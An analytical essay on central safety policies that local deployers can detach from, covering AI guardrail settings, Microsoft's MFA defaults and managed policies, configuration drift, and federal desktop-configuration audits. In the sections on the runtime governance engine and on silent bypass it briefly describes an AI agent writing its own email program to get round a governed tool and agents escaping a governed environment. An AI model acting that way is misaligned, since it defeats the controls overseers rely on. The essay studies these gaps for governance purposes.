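# Central safety policies that local AI deployers can switch off: what keeps them in force

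## How a central safety policy reaches a deployment, and how it comes off

A central safety policy for AI is a set of controls that one body writes and sends to many separate deployments of an AI system. Suppose a company's head office requires a content filter on every AI application in its forty departments. The filter reads each prompt and answer and blocks material about subjects such as violence and self-harm. One department handles insurance claims for road accidents, and the filter keeps blocking its case files, so the department's administrator switches it off in the settings. Head office still requires the filter in all forty departments, but it now runs in only thirty-nine.

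Google's Model Armor works this way. It screens the prompts and responses of AI applications on Google's cloud, and an organisation can set a minimum level of screening, called a floor, for all its projects. Where a project's floor conflicts with the organisation's, however, the project's applies. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* states that "Local settings are always applied". A project's administrator can inherit the organisation's floor, write a custom one or choose "Disable", after which none of the inherited detection rules apply. The organisation's floor is therefore closer to a default than a minimum. Changing a project's setting requires a particular administrator's role, so head office's control depends partly on who holds that role.

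### The parties

The model developer trains the AI model. The central authority, which may be a vendor, a head office or a government office, writes the safety policy and distributes it. The deployer is the organisation or unit that runs the system locally and can change its settings. Detaching the central policy means stopping it from applying to one deployment by any means, whether openly or silently.

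EU law defines these roles a little differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the AI Act's definitions, defines a "provider" as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. The deployer would therefore normally be the whole insurance company, including both head office and the claims department. But the claims department matters more to whether a filter keeps running, because it can switch the filter off. One body can also hold two roles, as when a head office is the central authority for its departments and a deployer to its software vendor.

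Most of the controls discussed here are guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the AI model that check its inputs, outputs or actions. They reach a deployment as settings. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes Amazon's version, in which an administrator names one guardrail in a central account and the cloud service applies it to every model call from the member accounts. Guardrails are so easy to remove largely because removing one leaves the model unchanged.

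### Why a centre would allow it

The plainest reason to switch off a central policy is that deployers know what their text is for. On Microsoft Q&A, the company's public help forum, a user at a forensic engineering firm complained that a violence filter was blocking the firm's case data, which used the same descriptions as court records and insurance claims. This is one customer's account of one fault, but it is plausible, because a filter that receives only the text can't take its purpose into account.

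Microsoft allows for such work in Copilot Chat, its workplace assistant. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, they can give chosen users, such as investigators, lawyers or social workers, a switch that turns off the filter on harmful content. The filter comes back on with each new conversation. Users cannot switch off some other protections, including the defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Microsoft tells administrators that the switch does not cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, but it tells users that the switch covers its agents too. An administrator who had read only the guidance for administrators could misjudge what staff can turn off.

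Another reason to let deployers switch off a policy is to win their consent. A vendor can't order its customers to adopt a policy the way a head office can order its departments, so it has to persuade them. Customers have less to fear from accepting a policy if they can leave it later. Treaty withdrawal clauses rest on similar reasoning. However, an easy exit may also attract members who never meant to stay.

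Then there are faults in the policy itself. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe a central engine that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent takes it. (Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds such an engine.) Each policy *j* gives the action a score π<sub>j</sub> between 0 and 1, the probability that the action breaks that policy. The engine combines the scores into the probability that the action breaks at least one:

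v = 1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − π<sub>n</sub>)

If ten policies each score an action at 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.40. An engine that stops everything above 0.3 would stop this action, though no single policy scored it near that limit. A new policy that looks reasonable in isolation can therefore block useful work when combined with the others, and in this design it reaches every agent at once. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have done. If the centre skips that step, a deployer with a right to detach can remove the policy while the centre fixes the mistake.

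A department that merely finds the filter annoying can cite any of these reasons. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where every action must pass through the engine. They hold that only enforced compliance gives guarantees anyone can verify. But they concede that enforcement assumes the agent stays inside the governed environment, and that an agent able to write and run code may get out of it. A policy that nobody can detach from therefore seems to be more an engineering goal than something already built.

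### Five routes out

Switching the filter off on the settings page is the most visible way for a policy to stop applying, but the claims department could have got the same result in any of five ways.

| Route | What happens | Example | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | The rules let the deployer leave without approval | The department sets the filter to "off" on a page that offers the choice | Yes |
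| Waiver | An official approves an exception from a named requirement | The department gets six months without the violence filter and keeps the rest | Yes |
| Reclassification | Someone declares the deployment outside the policy's scope | The department relabels its assistant a test system | Sometimes |
| Configuration drift | Actual settings move away from the prescribed ones | A technician rebuilds the application from a template older than the filter | None of a decision, though a check can find the gap |
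| Silent bypass | Someone deliberately goes round the control and tells nobody | Staff paste case files into their personal AI accounts | None, except stray traces |

An opt-out leaves little record. In Google's product, the project's settings tab still shows the disabled status, so anyone at head office who looks there will see it, but the status alone doesn't show why the administrator opted out.

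A waiver can leave a much fuller record. For example, any customer may adjust the filter thresholds on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, but according to Microsoft's *Content filters*, only customers with the company's approval may turn the filters off. Microsoft's *Exemption structure*, part of the manual for Azure Policy, a service that checks an organisation's cloud systems against its rules, shows what a good file on such a decision might hold. The sample exemption there gives the team that asked, the office that approved, the date, a ticket number and an expiry date. After that date the exemption no longer applies, but the service keeps it on file. All of those fields are optional, however, so an organisation can leave them blank and have a waiver with no recorded reason and no expiry date.

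When a deployer takes a system off a policy by reclassifying it, whether the change is visible depends on how it is recorded. Azure Policy has two ways to let a system off a rule. Microsoft explains that an exempted system stays in the compliance report under the label "Exempted", while an excluded system is outside the rule's scope, so the service neither evaluates nor counts it. If ten of a hundred applications lack the required filter, exempting them produces a report on all hundred with ten labelled, whereas excluding them produces a report on ninety, all compliant. Microsoft recommends exclusion for permanent and broad cases such as test environments. That is sensible advice, but a department that wanted to keep systems out of the report could give the same reason.

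The EU's AI Act is stricter on this point. Its Annex III lists uses that normally count as high-risk, but a provider may take its own system out of that category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Article 6* requires the provider to document this assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the assessment to the authorities on request. The Commission later proposed dropping the registration requirement, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the amending deal, reports that the Parliament and the Council restored it with simplified content.

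Drift leaves no such file, because nobody decided anything. Comparing actual settings with prescribed ones reveals it, and the usual next step is to restore the prescribed ones. Together, these steps are called reconciliation. Reconciliation does little against a silent bypass, where the official settings may be correct but the work is done elsewhere. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes monitoring the firm's devices and network to catch staff who use personal AI accounts for company data, but it tests the idea only through an analysis on paper. An AI agent can also bypass a policy itself. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own small program for sending email and so avoids the email tool that the policy governs.

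### Measuring what is left

A central authority that counts only open departures will miss much of this. A fuller measure is adherence, the share of all deployments in which the control really works. It is the product of three shares:

adherence = coverage × retention × operation in fact

Coverage is the share of all deployments that the policy reaches. Retention is the share of those reached that have not openly detached. Operation in fact is the share of those still formally attached in which the control works. Because each share is measured only among the deployments that remain after the previous step, multiplying the three is exact even if they are not independent.

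Suppose a company has 1,000 deployments, with coverage of 0.95, retention of 0.94 and operation in fact of 0.90. The policy reaches 950 deployments, 57 of them openly detach, and the filter works in 90% of the remaining 893, or about 804. Adherence is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.90, or about 0.80. Head office can truthfully report that 94% of the deployments it reached have kept the policy, even though the filter works in only about 80% of all deployments. Of the roughly 196 failures, 57 are open detachments, 50 are deployments the policy never reached, and about 89 are deployments where the filter is switched on but doesn't work.

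Coverage is hard to measure because it requires a count of every system, including those nobody reported. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for managing AI across a large company, describes departments that set up assistants, databases and agents independently, until the company may not know which systems exist or which policies govern them. The count should also include reclassified systems, because if the centre quietly drops them, reported coverage rises without any real improvement.

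A policy can fail to operate even when every setting looks right. In another exchange on Microsoft Q&A, a customer had attached a custom filter to a model, but it triggered only in the test window and not when an agent called the same model. The reply suggested that the route through the agent might not be applying the filter. A milder case is the "Inspect only" mode in Google's product, which detects violations but lets them through. Someone has to send a test prompt to check whether the policy is working, which is the last set-up step in AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026).

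Ordinary computer security already treats the three shares as separate jobs. FedRAMP is a US federal programme that vets cloud services, and its *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces a catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST. One control covers keeping an inventory of components, another covers documenting and approving deviations from the prescribed settings, and a third covers verifying after a change that the affected controls are "operating as intended". FedRAMP includes the first two in its baselines for Classes B, C and D, but the third only for C and D.

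Under the formula, a right to leave might also raise adherence by persuading more deployers to join. If only 60% of deployers joined a policy with no exit, its adherence could never pass 0.60, however well it retained them. The detachable policy in the example reaches 0.80 despite its losses. These figures are invented, and whether exits increase membership that much would have to be tested. Higher adherence is not always better, because the formula counts a forensic engineer's justified waiver as a loss, just like a careless opt-out, and gives a small internal tool the same weight as a system that serves millions.

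### Why computer fleets and treaties

Applying the formula to AI with real numbers would require knowing how often deployers detach, by which route and for how long. Public figures on this appear to be scarce. Vendors' manuals explain how to work the switches, but not how many customers use them. Related data are also thin. Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there were not yet enough labelled records to calibrate their policy scores.

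The same arrangement has existed for longer in device management and international treaties. Administrators of computer or medical device fleets send one configuration to many machines whose local users can change it, and the machines can log what happens. Treaties bind states that can still leave, and a formal withdrawal is public and dated. Fleets are better for studying drift and silent bypass, and treaties are better for studying consent and open exit.

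A fleet manager can often restore a changed setting, sometimes automatically and before anyone has noticed the change; the NIST catalogue includes a control for automatic responses to unauthorised changes. When a state leaves a treaty, the other members can argue, bargain or retaliate, but only the state can decide to come back. AI deployments include both kinds of case. A head office that still controls the claims department's cloud account can turn the filter on again overnight, but a vendor can't do that for a customer who has moved the work to another company's model.

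## Microsoft's login protection: on by default, with a right to refuse

Microsoft has spent years trying to get its business customers to adopt multifactor authentication (MFA), which they were free to refuse, and it has published figures on how many have adopted it. With MFA, anyone signing in must give a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Microsoft says MFA can block more than 99% of attempts to take over an account.

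Each organisation on Microsoft's cloud has a tenant, a separate space that holds its user accounts and settings. A tenant may belong to a five-person shop or to a multinational. In this case, Microsoft is the central authority, the organisation is the deployer, and the tenant is the deployment.

Where Microsoft sets the rules, MFA is close to universal. In 2013 it began requiring a second factor on consumer accounts, such as those for Outlook.com and Xbox. According to Microsoft, a new account has 60 days to comply before the company blocks sign-ins, so every account older than that has a second factor. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that MFA that resists fake login pages protects 99.97% of "user/device pairs" inside the company. Business customers set their own login rules, however, so Microsoft had to persuade them to use MFA.

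### From promotion to defaults

Persuasion did very little to increase MFA use. In 2017, after several promotional campaigns, 0.7% of the business service's monthly active users had MFA. Microsoft made it free for all customers in 2018, and a year later the share was 1.8%. The company estimated that full adoption would take another 50 years at that rate, though a straight line through its two figures gives nearer 90. In *Introducing security defaults*, Weinert (2020), who ran identity security at Microsoft, wrote that on the most optimistic measure about 9% of organisational users ever met an MFA check. That measure counts anyone who ever used MFA, so it doesn't contradict the monthly figure, but 9% is still low for a free product.

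In October 2019 Microsoft introduced security defaults, a bundle of login settings that it switches on when a customer creates a tenant. The bundle requires all users to register for MFA. Administrators must use it every time they sign in, and other users must use it when Microsoft judges it necessary, for instance on a new device. The bundle also blocks older login protocols that don't support MFA, because an attacker could use them to bypass it. An administrator can opt out of the whole bundle on a settings page.

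More than 80% of new tenants left security defaults on. In 2022 Microsoft began extending them to existing tenants, and more than 94% of the tenants it reached kept them. Overall use of MFA rose above 25% after the defaults were introduced for new tenants, which Microsoft attributes partly to changes in work during the pandemic. In November 2023 it was just over 37%.

### How 94% and 37% can both be true

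The 94% is a share of existing tenants where Microsoft had switched the defaults on, while the 37% is a share of people across all tenants. In a hypothetical group of 100 tenants, 95 have ten users each and five have a thousand each. If Microsoft switches security defaults on in the 95 small tenants, 94% of them keep the setting, and everyone in those that keep it uses MFA, the defaults protect about 893 of 5,950 people, or 15%.

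A rough calculation with the adherence formula suggests that most of the loss came from low coverage. Microsoft said in 2023 that security defaults accounted for more than half of all MFA use, which would be about 19% of users. The rest of the 37% who used MFA belonged to customers who had set it up in some other way. If retention was 0.94 by users as well as by tenants, and everyone in a tenant with the defaults on counted as an MFA user, then coverage would have been only about 0.20, because 0.20 × 0.94 × 1 ≈ 0.19.

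True coverage was probably higher, since an ordinary user in a protected tenant might go a month without being asked for MFA. But most of the shortfall came from users the defaults had never reached. In this example, overall use would have risen by only about one percentage point if every tenant had kept the defaults on.

### Who stayed

Microsoft's rollout to existing tenants targeted customers who had not changed any security setting since they started (Weinert, 2022, *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*). It began with those who had no login rules of their own, had never used security defaults and were not actively using old login software. This left out most of the customers with an obvious reason to refuse. The remaining administrators received an email and then a prompt at sign-in, where they could accept, opt out or postpone the decision for up to 14 days.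 Weinert notes that many of these organisations have no IT team. The 94% is therefore good evidence about customers who leave their settings alone, but poor evidence about organisations with a security department, such as a bank.

The 80% for new tenants comes from a broader group, but it may overstate how many customers chose to keep the defaults. Microsoft applied them even to trial tenants, and an abandoned trial may well count as having kept them. In January 2020, about three months after the launch, only a few hundred of some 65,000 tenants had opted out, or around 1%. By late 2023, the share among new tenants could have been anything up to 20%. The groups are not identical, but retention figures are hard to interpret without knowing how long a period they cover.

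Leaving also doesn't always weaken security. According to Weinert, most tenants that left early on wanted to use Conditional Access, Microsoft's paid tool for writing more detailed login rules, which requires switching security defaults off first. The tenants that left therefore include some with better protection than before and some with none, and Microsoft's retention figures don't separate them.

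Microsoft also reported that tenants with security defaults suffered "80 percent fewer compromises" than tenants without them. The two groups differed in much more than this setting, so the comparison was not controlled. Tenants that actively used old login protocols stayed out of the early rollout. Microsoft finds that more than 99% of password-spray attacks, which try common passwords on many accounts, go through those protocols, so the group without the defaults contained many of the easiest targets. But that group also included customers with stricter rules of their own, which made the gap smaller.

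In 2022 Weinert gave the same 80% figure, but this time as a comparison with the "overall tenant population", which includes the tenants that have the defaults. Microsoft could have made a much better estimate during its gradual rollout by randomly choosing which eligible tenants got the defaults first and comparing them with those still waiting. MFA clearly stops many attacks, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how many of them the default prevented.

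### Does inertia explain it?

The simplest explanation for the high retention is that only leaving requires a decision. Randomised experiments show that this effect exists. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to a workplace savings plan that either enrolled them automatically or required them to sign up. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the main causes were the mental effort of working out what to do and the habit of putting it off.

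Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with about 74,000 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations, though results varied widely and two studies found the opposite effect. By a standard statistical conversion, the average effect multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 3.4. That would raise uptake from 50% to 77%, or from 9%, Weinert's optimistic figure for MFA, to about 25%, compared with more than 80% among Microsoft's new tenants.

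An average default effect therefore looks too small to explain Microsoft's result. Part of the gap may arise because the 9% counts users and the 80% counts tenants. Inertia may also be stronger here than in most experiments, because participants usually see the choice in front of them, while many administrators have probably never opened the settings page. Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that defaults work better when people take them as a recommendation, and Microsoft's menu labels the off position "Disabled (not recommended)".

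The inconvenience of keeping the protection on probably matters at least as much. Security defaults ask most users for a second factor only occasionally. A customer whose old mail program stopped working would have had a much stronger reason to opt out, but Microsoft had kept many such customers out of the rollout. An AI filter that blocks an insurer's accident files every day is more like the broken mail program than the occasional login prompt. Inertia can keep a control in place when nobody much minds it, but this case gives little reason to think it would preserve one that interferes with work.

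Customers who do nothing can also stay enrolled when a policy changes. A customer who accepted security defaults in 2019 and has done nothing since now has a rather different policy. At first, users in a tenant with security defaults could delay registering for up to 14 days. Gupta (2024), in *Update to security defaults*, announced the end of that grace period, from December 2024 for new tenants and January 2025 for existing ones. In September 2026, Microsoft began making passkeys, which replace the password with a key held on the user's device, the default way to sign in across the service (Microsoft, 2026).

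Until recently, a customer who disliked one part of Microsoft's security defaults had to turn them all off. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Security Defaults Adds Individual Controls For MFA And Authentication Protection*, reports that Microsoft is introducing separate controls. Fewer customers might then turn off all the protections, but the change might also encourage customers who would have kept them all to turn some off.

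### Policies that switch themselves on

Larger customers need exceptions that security defaults don't allow, so many of them use Conditional Access, which applies rules such as "if an administrator opens the admin portal, require MFA". In November 2023 Microsoft announced that it would start adding its own ready-made rules, called Microsoft-managed policies, to these customers' tenants.

A managed policy starts in report-only mode. It checks each sign-in and logs what it would have done, but blocks nobody. If the log shows that the policy would have stopped an account that runs the nightly backup, the administrator can deal with that account before the policy takes effect. Kaptein and colleagues recommend this kind of trial for rules on AI agents. Microsoft adds a deadline. It sends a notice by email and through its message centre, and turns the policy on if the administrator does nothing.

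An administrator who does respond has several choices:

- **Turn the policy on early.**
- **Exclude some users, groups or roles.** Microsoft recommends this for emergency accounts, so that a fault in the login system doesn't lock everyone out.
- **Clone the policy and edit the copy.** The copy is the customer's own rule, so Microsoft's later updates to the original presumably don't reach it.
- **Switch the policy off.** The administrator can't delete or rename it, so it stays visible in the list, and an audit log records changes.

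Exclusions are the least noticeable of these ways to opt out. Microsoft now adds new users to a policy automatically when they meet its criteria, which keeps coverage from shrinking as an organisation grows. But Microsoft also preserves every exclusion, and its documentation mentions no expiry date, so an account that an administrator excluded because of a temporary problem may still be outside the policy years later.

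The early results suggest that a trial without a deadline wouldn't have achieved much. The first three managed policies covered administrators in 14 powerful roles, users with an older form of MFA, and sign-ins that looked high-risk. Gupta (2024) reported in *Act now* that Microsoft had placed them in more than 500,000 tenants in report-only mode, and that administrators who then turned them on or customised them had protected over 900,000 users. That is fewer than two users per tenant. A low number is not surprising, because one of the policies applies only to administrators, but many customers had evidently left the policies in report-only mode.

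The deadline also annoyed people. In comments on Gupta (2024), *Auto rollout of Conditional Access policies in Microsoft Entra ID*, customers who already had stricter rules called automatic activation invasive. A consultant described advising clients to switch the policies off if they had no plans to introduce them yet. A deadline can prevent opt-outs, but it can also cause them, since some of those clients might not have opted out if Microsoft had let them decide later.

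Microsoft made some concessions. Redmondmag's *Conditional Access Policies Activation* (2024) reported in January that activation would begin in February and March. In March, Gupta announced more time for the first three policies and said Microsoft would not activate a policy if the customer already had an equal or stricter one running.

Since then the review period has become much shorter. In 2023 customers had 90 days to review a policy before it was activated, and in late 2024 Microsoft still promised at least that long, with 28 days' notice. By May 2026 Microsoft had halved the minimum to 45 days. Entradiff's *Managed Policies*, a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows a further cut to 30 days, with two weeks' notice. In some cases Microsoft may act even sooner, if it says so in its messages.

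A shorter trial protects customers sooner but reveals less about how a policy will affect them. Thirty days of logs will usually miss an account that signs in once a quarter to file a tax return, and an administrator on a three-week holiday could miss the whole notice period. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many customers switch managed policies off, so it is unknown whether the shorter trial affects how many keep them on. In May 2026 the list of managed policies also included one for AI agents, in preview, that denies them access to an organisation's resources if Microsoft's detection system rates them high-risk.

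### Where Microsoft removed the exit

In August 2024 Microsoft announced that it would make multi-factor authentication (MFA) compulsory, rather than just a default, for logins to the tools that run Azure, its cloud computing platform. It tells customers "There's no way to opt out." An intruder with an administrator's login to these tools can change or delete a company's systems.

Enforcement began in October 2024 with the web portals for Azure, user accounts and device management, and expanded to the Microsoft 365 admin centre from February 2025. A second phase covers command-line tools and programming interfaces when someone uses them to create, change or delete something. Microsoft postponed this phase several times. CRN's *Microsoft Details Phased Mandatory MFA Rollout For Azure Users* reported a plan for early 2025, Microsoft later set the date for 1 September, and the phase began on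 1 October 2025.

The compulsory rule blocks most of the opt-outs that the managed policies allow. It overrides exclusions, and it applies to emergency accounts and to tenants used only for testing. But Microsoft doesn't enforce it in its separate clouds for the US government and some other jurisdictions. Microsoft also exempts workload identities, which are accounts for software rather than people, and encourages customers to move automated jobs to them. This is reasonable, because a program can't answer a prompt on a phone, but it means that changing an account's type exempts it from the rule.

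Customers could postpone the first phase until 30 September 2025 and the second until 1 July 2026, but they could not opt out permanently. Once the second phase has begun, a customer can still ask Microsoft's support staff to lift it temporarily, which is effectively a waiver. Unlike an ordinary opt-out, a postponement expires by itself, like a pause in Windows Update, so a customer who forgets about it still ends up protected.

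Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* reports that enforcement for the Azure portal reached 100% of tenants in March 2025. Customers could still postpone enforcement then, so the figure presumably includes some that had chosen a later date. It is also a poor measure of overall MFA use, because the rule covers only people who sign in to the administrative tools.

The latest overall figure for MFA use that Microsoft appears to have published is 41%, from 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day as threat actors collaborate* describes this as a share of enterprise customers, while Practical 365's *Digital Defense Month* describes it as a share of those customers' users, which fits better with the previous year's 37%. Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025) puts MFA use at 70% among the workforce users of Okta, a rival login company.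 But Okta's customers chose a specialist login product, so they may well care more about security than Microsoft's average customer.

Microsoft has given dates for the second phase but, it seems, no completion figure. In March 2026, five months after enforcement was supposed to begin, a customer asked on the Microsoft Learn forum why command-line tools still did not require MFA. The reply was that the rollout was gradual and that tenants could postpone it.

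## Configuration drift in servers and cloud systems

A central policy can stop working without anyone deciding to abandon it. In a large fleet of servers or office computers, staff change settings to deal with urgent problems, and updates fail halfway. After a year, many machines may no longer match the prescribed configuration. Administrators deal with this configuration drift mainly through reconciliation, which means comparing each machine's settings with the prescribed ones and correcting any that differ. Software can repeat this every hour or every day.

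### One setting, from central file to server and back

Suppose a company wants every server to keep an audit log, a record of who did what on the machine. The security team writes "audit log: on" in a central file, which makes "on" the prescribed state. A management tool reads the file, finds that a new server has its log off, and switches it on. The server's actual state now matches the prescribed one.

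The log fills the server's disk, and the application stops. The engineer on call switches the log off, and the application recovers. An hour later the tool runs again, finds that the server's setting no longer matches the file, and switches the log back on. Unless someone has freed disk space, the application will soon stop again.

The tool usually also keeps its own record of what it deployed. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this record from the configuration that engineers declare and from the live state of the cloud. The paper studies Terraform, the most widely used tool for managing cloud systems through configuration files. Terraform can detect a change to a server it already manages, but it can't discover a server that someone created without it. The loop may therefore find no differences while missing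 whole systems, which is a failure of coverage in terms of the adherence formula.

### Why engineers go round the central file

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, drew on interviews with a major cloud provider to explain why engineers bypass the central process. They describe three typical situations:

- **Incident response.** During an outage, engineers need a fix at once, and a direct command is faster than editing and deploying a file.
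- **Performance tuning.** An engineer looking for the best value of a setting may try many of them. Each trial takes one click in a dashboard, but a new deployment if it goes through the file.
- **Debugging.** Engineers switch on extra logging or build temporary dashboards while they look for a fault, and the central tools give little support for this.

In all of these cases the change may be sensible, but drift arises because nobody copies it back into the central file. The interviews show why this happens but don't measure how often.

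Some drift happens without any action by an engineer. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) cites automatic software updates and bugs in the management tools, which can leave a new server running without the right access rules and raise no error.

Restoring the prescribed setting isn't always the right response. NSync, a system built by Yang and colleagues, instead updates the central file to match the change. It reads the cloud provider's log of changes and uses a language model to infer what the engineer was trying to do. The researchers tested it on 372 changes they had introduced into five Terraform projects. NSync produced a correct update within three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for a standard AI agent. On a single attempt, the rates were 80% and 49%.

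Adopting local changes makes sense for server size but is risky for a safety control. If an engineer switched off the audit log for one night, a tool that adopts local changes could write "off" into the central file, and reconciliation would then keep the log off. A central authority that uses such a tool should probably require its own approval before any local change to a safety setting enters the central file.

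### How much drift builds up between checks

A simple model shows how much the frequency of checks matters. Suppose local changes hit each correctly set machine at a constant rate λ, and the tool restores every machine at intervals of length T. At time t after a restoration, the probability that a machine has drifted is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>. The average over the whole interval is

(1/T) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> (1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>) dt = 1 − (1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>)/(λT)

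With λ at 2% a day, the model gives these results:

| Restoration | Average share drifted | Share drifted just before restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1% | 2% |
| Weekly | 7% | 13% |
| Monthly | 25% | 45% |
| Quarterly | 54% | 83% |
| Yearly | 86% | Over 99% |

These figures are illustrative, and the 2% is invented. When λT is small, the average drift is close to λT/2, so checking twice as often roughly halves it.

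The model also assumes that every machine drifts at the same rate. If a tenth of the machines changed at 20% a day and the rest never changed, the average rate across a freshly restored fleet would still be 2%. But with monthly restoration, an average of only about 8% of machines would be drifted at any time, instead of 25%, because the same few machines would keep drifting. A central authority would then do better to find out what is wrong with those machines than to check the whole fleet more often.

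### Research tests and vendor surveys

Using the formula on a real fleet requires measuring λ, and published measurements appear to be rare. Researchers who build drift detectors usually introduce the drift themselves, as Yang and colleagues did. That is a reasonable way to test a detector, but it can't show how often drift happens in ordinary use.

*tfdrift* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents a tool that sorts configuration changes by severity, so that operators don't have to read an alert about every relabelled server. Bhagvanthakur introduced 62 changes into a test environment with 847 cloud resources. The tool cut the alerts from 62 to 17 and kept those for seven of the eight changes that affected security (87.5%, though the paper says 94%). For the frequency of drift in real organisations, the paper relies on a vendor's report that two-thirds see it every week.

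At first, 80% of the workspaces (the separately managed parts of the environment) failed to scan because files were missing. After a fix, 85% scanned successfully. A reconciliation loop can't correct drift in the other 15%.

A check can also run and return a misleading answer. Abuzakuk and colleagues altered monitoring tools so that they returned empty results instead of errors, then asked AI agents to detect and diagnose faults. An ordinary agent succeeded on 27% of tasks, compared with 28% when the tools worked. Their own two-agent system, which checks each property in two different ways, succeeded on 50%, compared with 44% when the tools worked. The two-agent system's better result with broken tools is odd, so these averages are probably noisy. They also come from one open-weight model, and stronger models may do better. Simple software has the same problem, since an empty log can mean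 either that nothing happened or that the logging has failed.

Reach Security's *New Research Finds Configuration Drift is Driving Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) reports that 97% of organisations had incidents linked to misconfiguration in the previous year. The company sells software for finding such problems. For the report, a polling firm surveyed 250 US security professionals at companies with at least 2,000 employees.

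This is very weak evidence of the rate of drift. The announcement counts near misses as well as breaches, and a tool may have been misconfigured since it was installed. The result is also for whole organisations, which used 35 security products on average. If each product had an independent 10% chance of causing an incident in a year, about 97% of organisations with 35 products would have at least one incident. The survey result is therefore compatible with each product working well in most years.

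The survey's respondents estimated that fixing a known problem took more than eight days on average. If accurate, this figure is more useful than the survey's more dramatic ones. In the model above, daily checks with immediate repair leave 1% of machines in a drifted state. If each repair took eight days, about 15% would be in that state, so frequent checks achieve little when repairs are slow.

### What inspectors found on government computers

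Better evidence comes from audits of the US government's standard desktop settings. In March 2007 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, ordered agencies to adopt a common configuration for Windows XP and Vista computers by February 2008. Version 1.0 of this Federal Desktop Core Configuration had 674 settings, such as minimum password length. Here OMB was the central authority, and the agencies were deployers who controlled their own machines.

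GAO's *Information Security* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, found that none of the 24 major agencies had applied every setting to every relevant computer by September 2009. Each had chosen its own subset. All 23 agencies that supplied a list of deviations had weakened some settings, and three had each weakened between 76 and 130, up to a fifth of the total. The most common deviation, at 21 agencies, concerned approved encryption methods.

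Many of these deviations had practical causes. Officials told GAO that settings had interfered with network printing, broken custom programs and blocked legitimate government websites. OMB had 40 settings removed from the draft after agencies tried them. The deadlines also made proper testing difficult, since agencies had to submit implementation plans about three months before they learned what the settings were.

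The lists show what agencies admitted to, but checking the actual settings required testing the machines. *Evaluation of Information Technology System Configuration* (2009), by the Interior Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), tested 560 computers. Compliance with the mandatory settings averaged 68%. Five offices averaged at least 90%, and another five were below 60%. Compliance was only 45% on computers managed separately from the department's central directory.

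The inspectors found several of the routes out of a policy in the same department:

- Offices reported 323 deviations of their own, but the inspectors found no properly documented approval for any of them.
- Seventeen user accounts sat in a part of the directory normally reserved for printers, where the settings did not apply.
- A local administrator in Sacramento had changed the settings on 115 laptops, so their firewalls never came on.
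- Staff at another Sacramento office used a separate internet line to reach social networking sites that the department's filter blocked.

The 68% combines settings that offices never applied, settings that someone later changed, and settings that an office had a good reason to refuse, so it is not a drift rate. The inspectors gave no credit for deviations, even for four that the department approved during the inspection. Some offices complained that the testing software reported false problems, but they produced no examples when the inspectors asked.

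Self-reports were also unreliable, and some understated compliance. GAO describes independent tests at three other agencies, all of which had implemented the policy more fully than they had reported.

The closest thing to a measurement of drift comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which installed a standard image, a master copy of Windows with secure settings already in place, on its computers. *Progress Has Been Slow in Implementing Federal Security Configurations on Employee Computers* (2009), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), cites a 2006 audit of 102 computers with this image. Only 42 were secure. The other 60 either met less than 90% of the prescribed settings or had at least one high-risk vulnerability.

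Because these computers had started with the secure image, most of the failures must have arisen later. TIGTA blamed system administrators, the only people with authority to change the settings. But some computers fell behind because the required configuration changed and they weren't updated. According to Computerwoche's *IRS slips on securing workers' computers*, a news report on the 2006 audit, 29 of the 102 computers lacked the latest update. Automatic installation had failed, the employees didn't know, and the administrators didn't follow up.

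According to LinuxSecurity's *IRS needs to tighten security settings*, the IRS had installed the image on 95% of its computers. If the sample was representative and no office had openly left the policy, adherence was 0.95 × 1 × 42/102, or about 39%, compared with the 95% suggested by counting only installations.

Even this audit doesn't yield a value for λ, because that would require knowing how long each computer had been running since its settings were last correct. A 59% failure rate would fit a drift rate of 2% a day over about six weeks, or 0.08% a day over three years. Logs from hospital infusion pumps come closer to giving a rate, because they can show when staff bypass the central drug library.

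Later inspections suggest that sustained central management can work. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that only 5% of its Windows XP computers had the department's version of the standard settings. DHS OIG's *Evaluation of DHS' Information Security Program for Fiscal Year 2018* (2019) found 97% or 98% compliance with the successor settings on workstations tested at three of the department's agencies. The 2009 figure is a share of computers and the later figures are shares of settings, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that difference.

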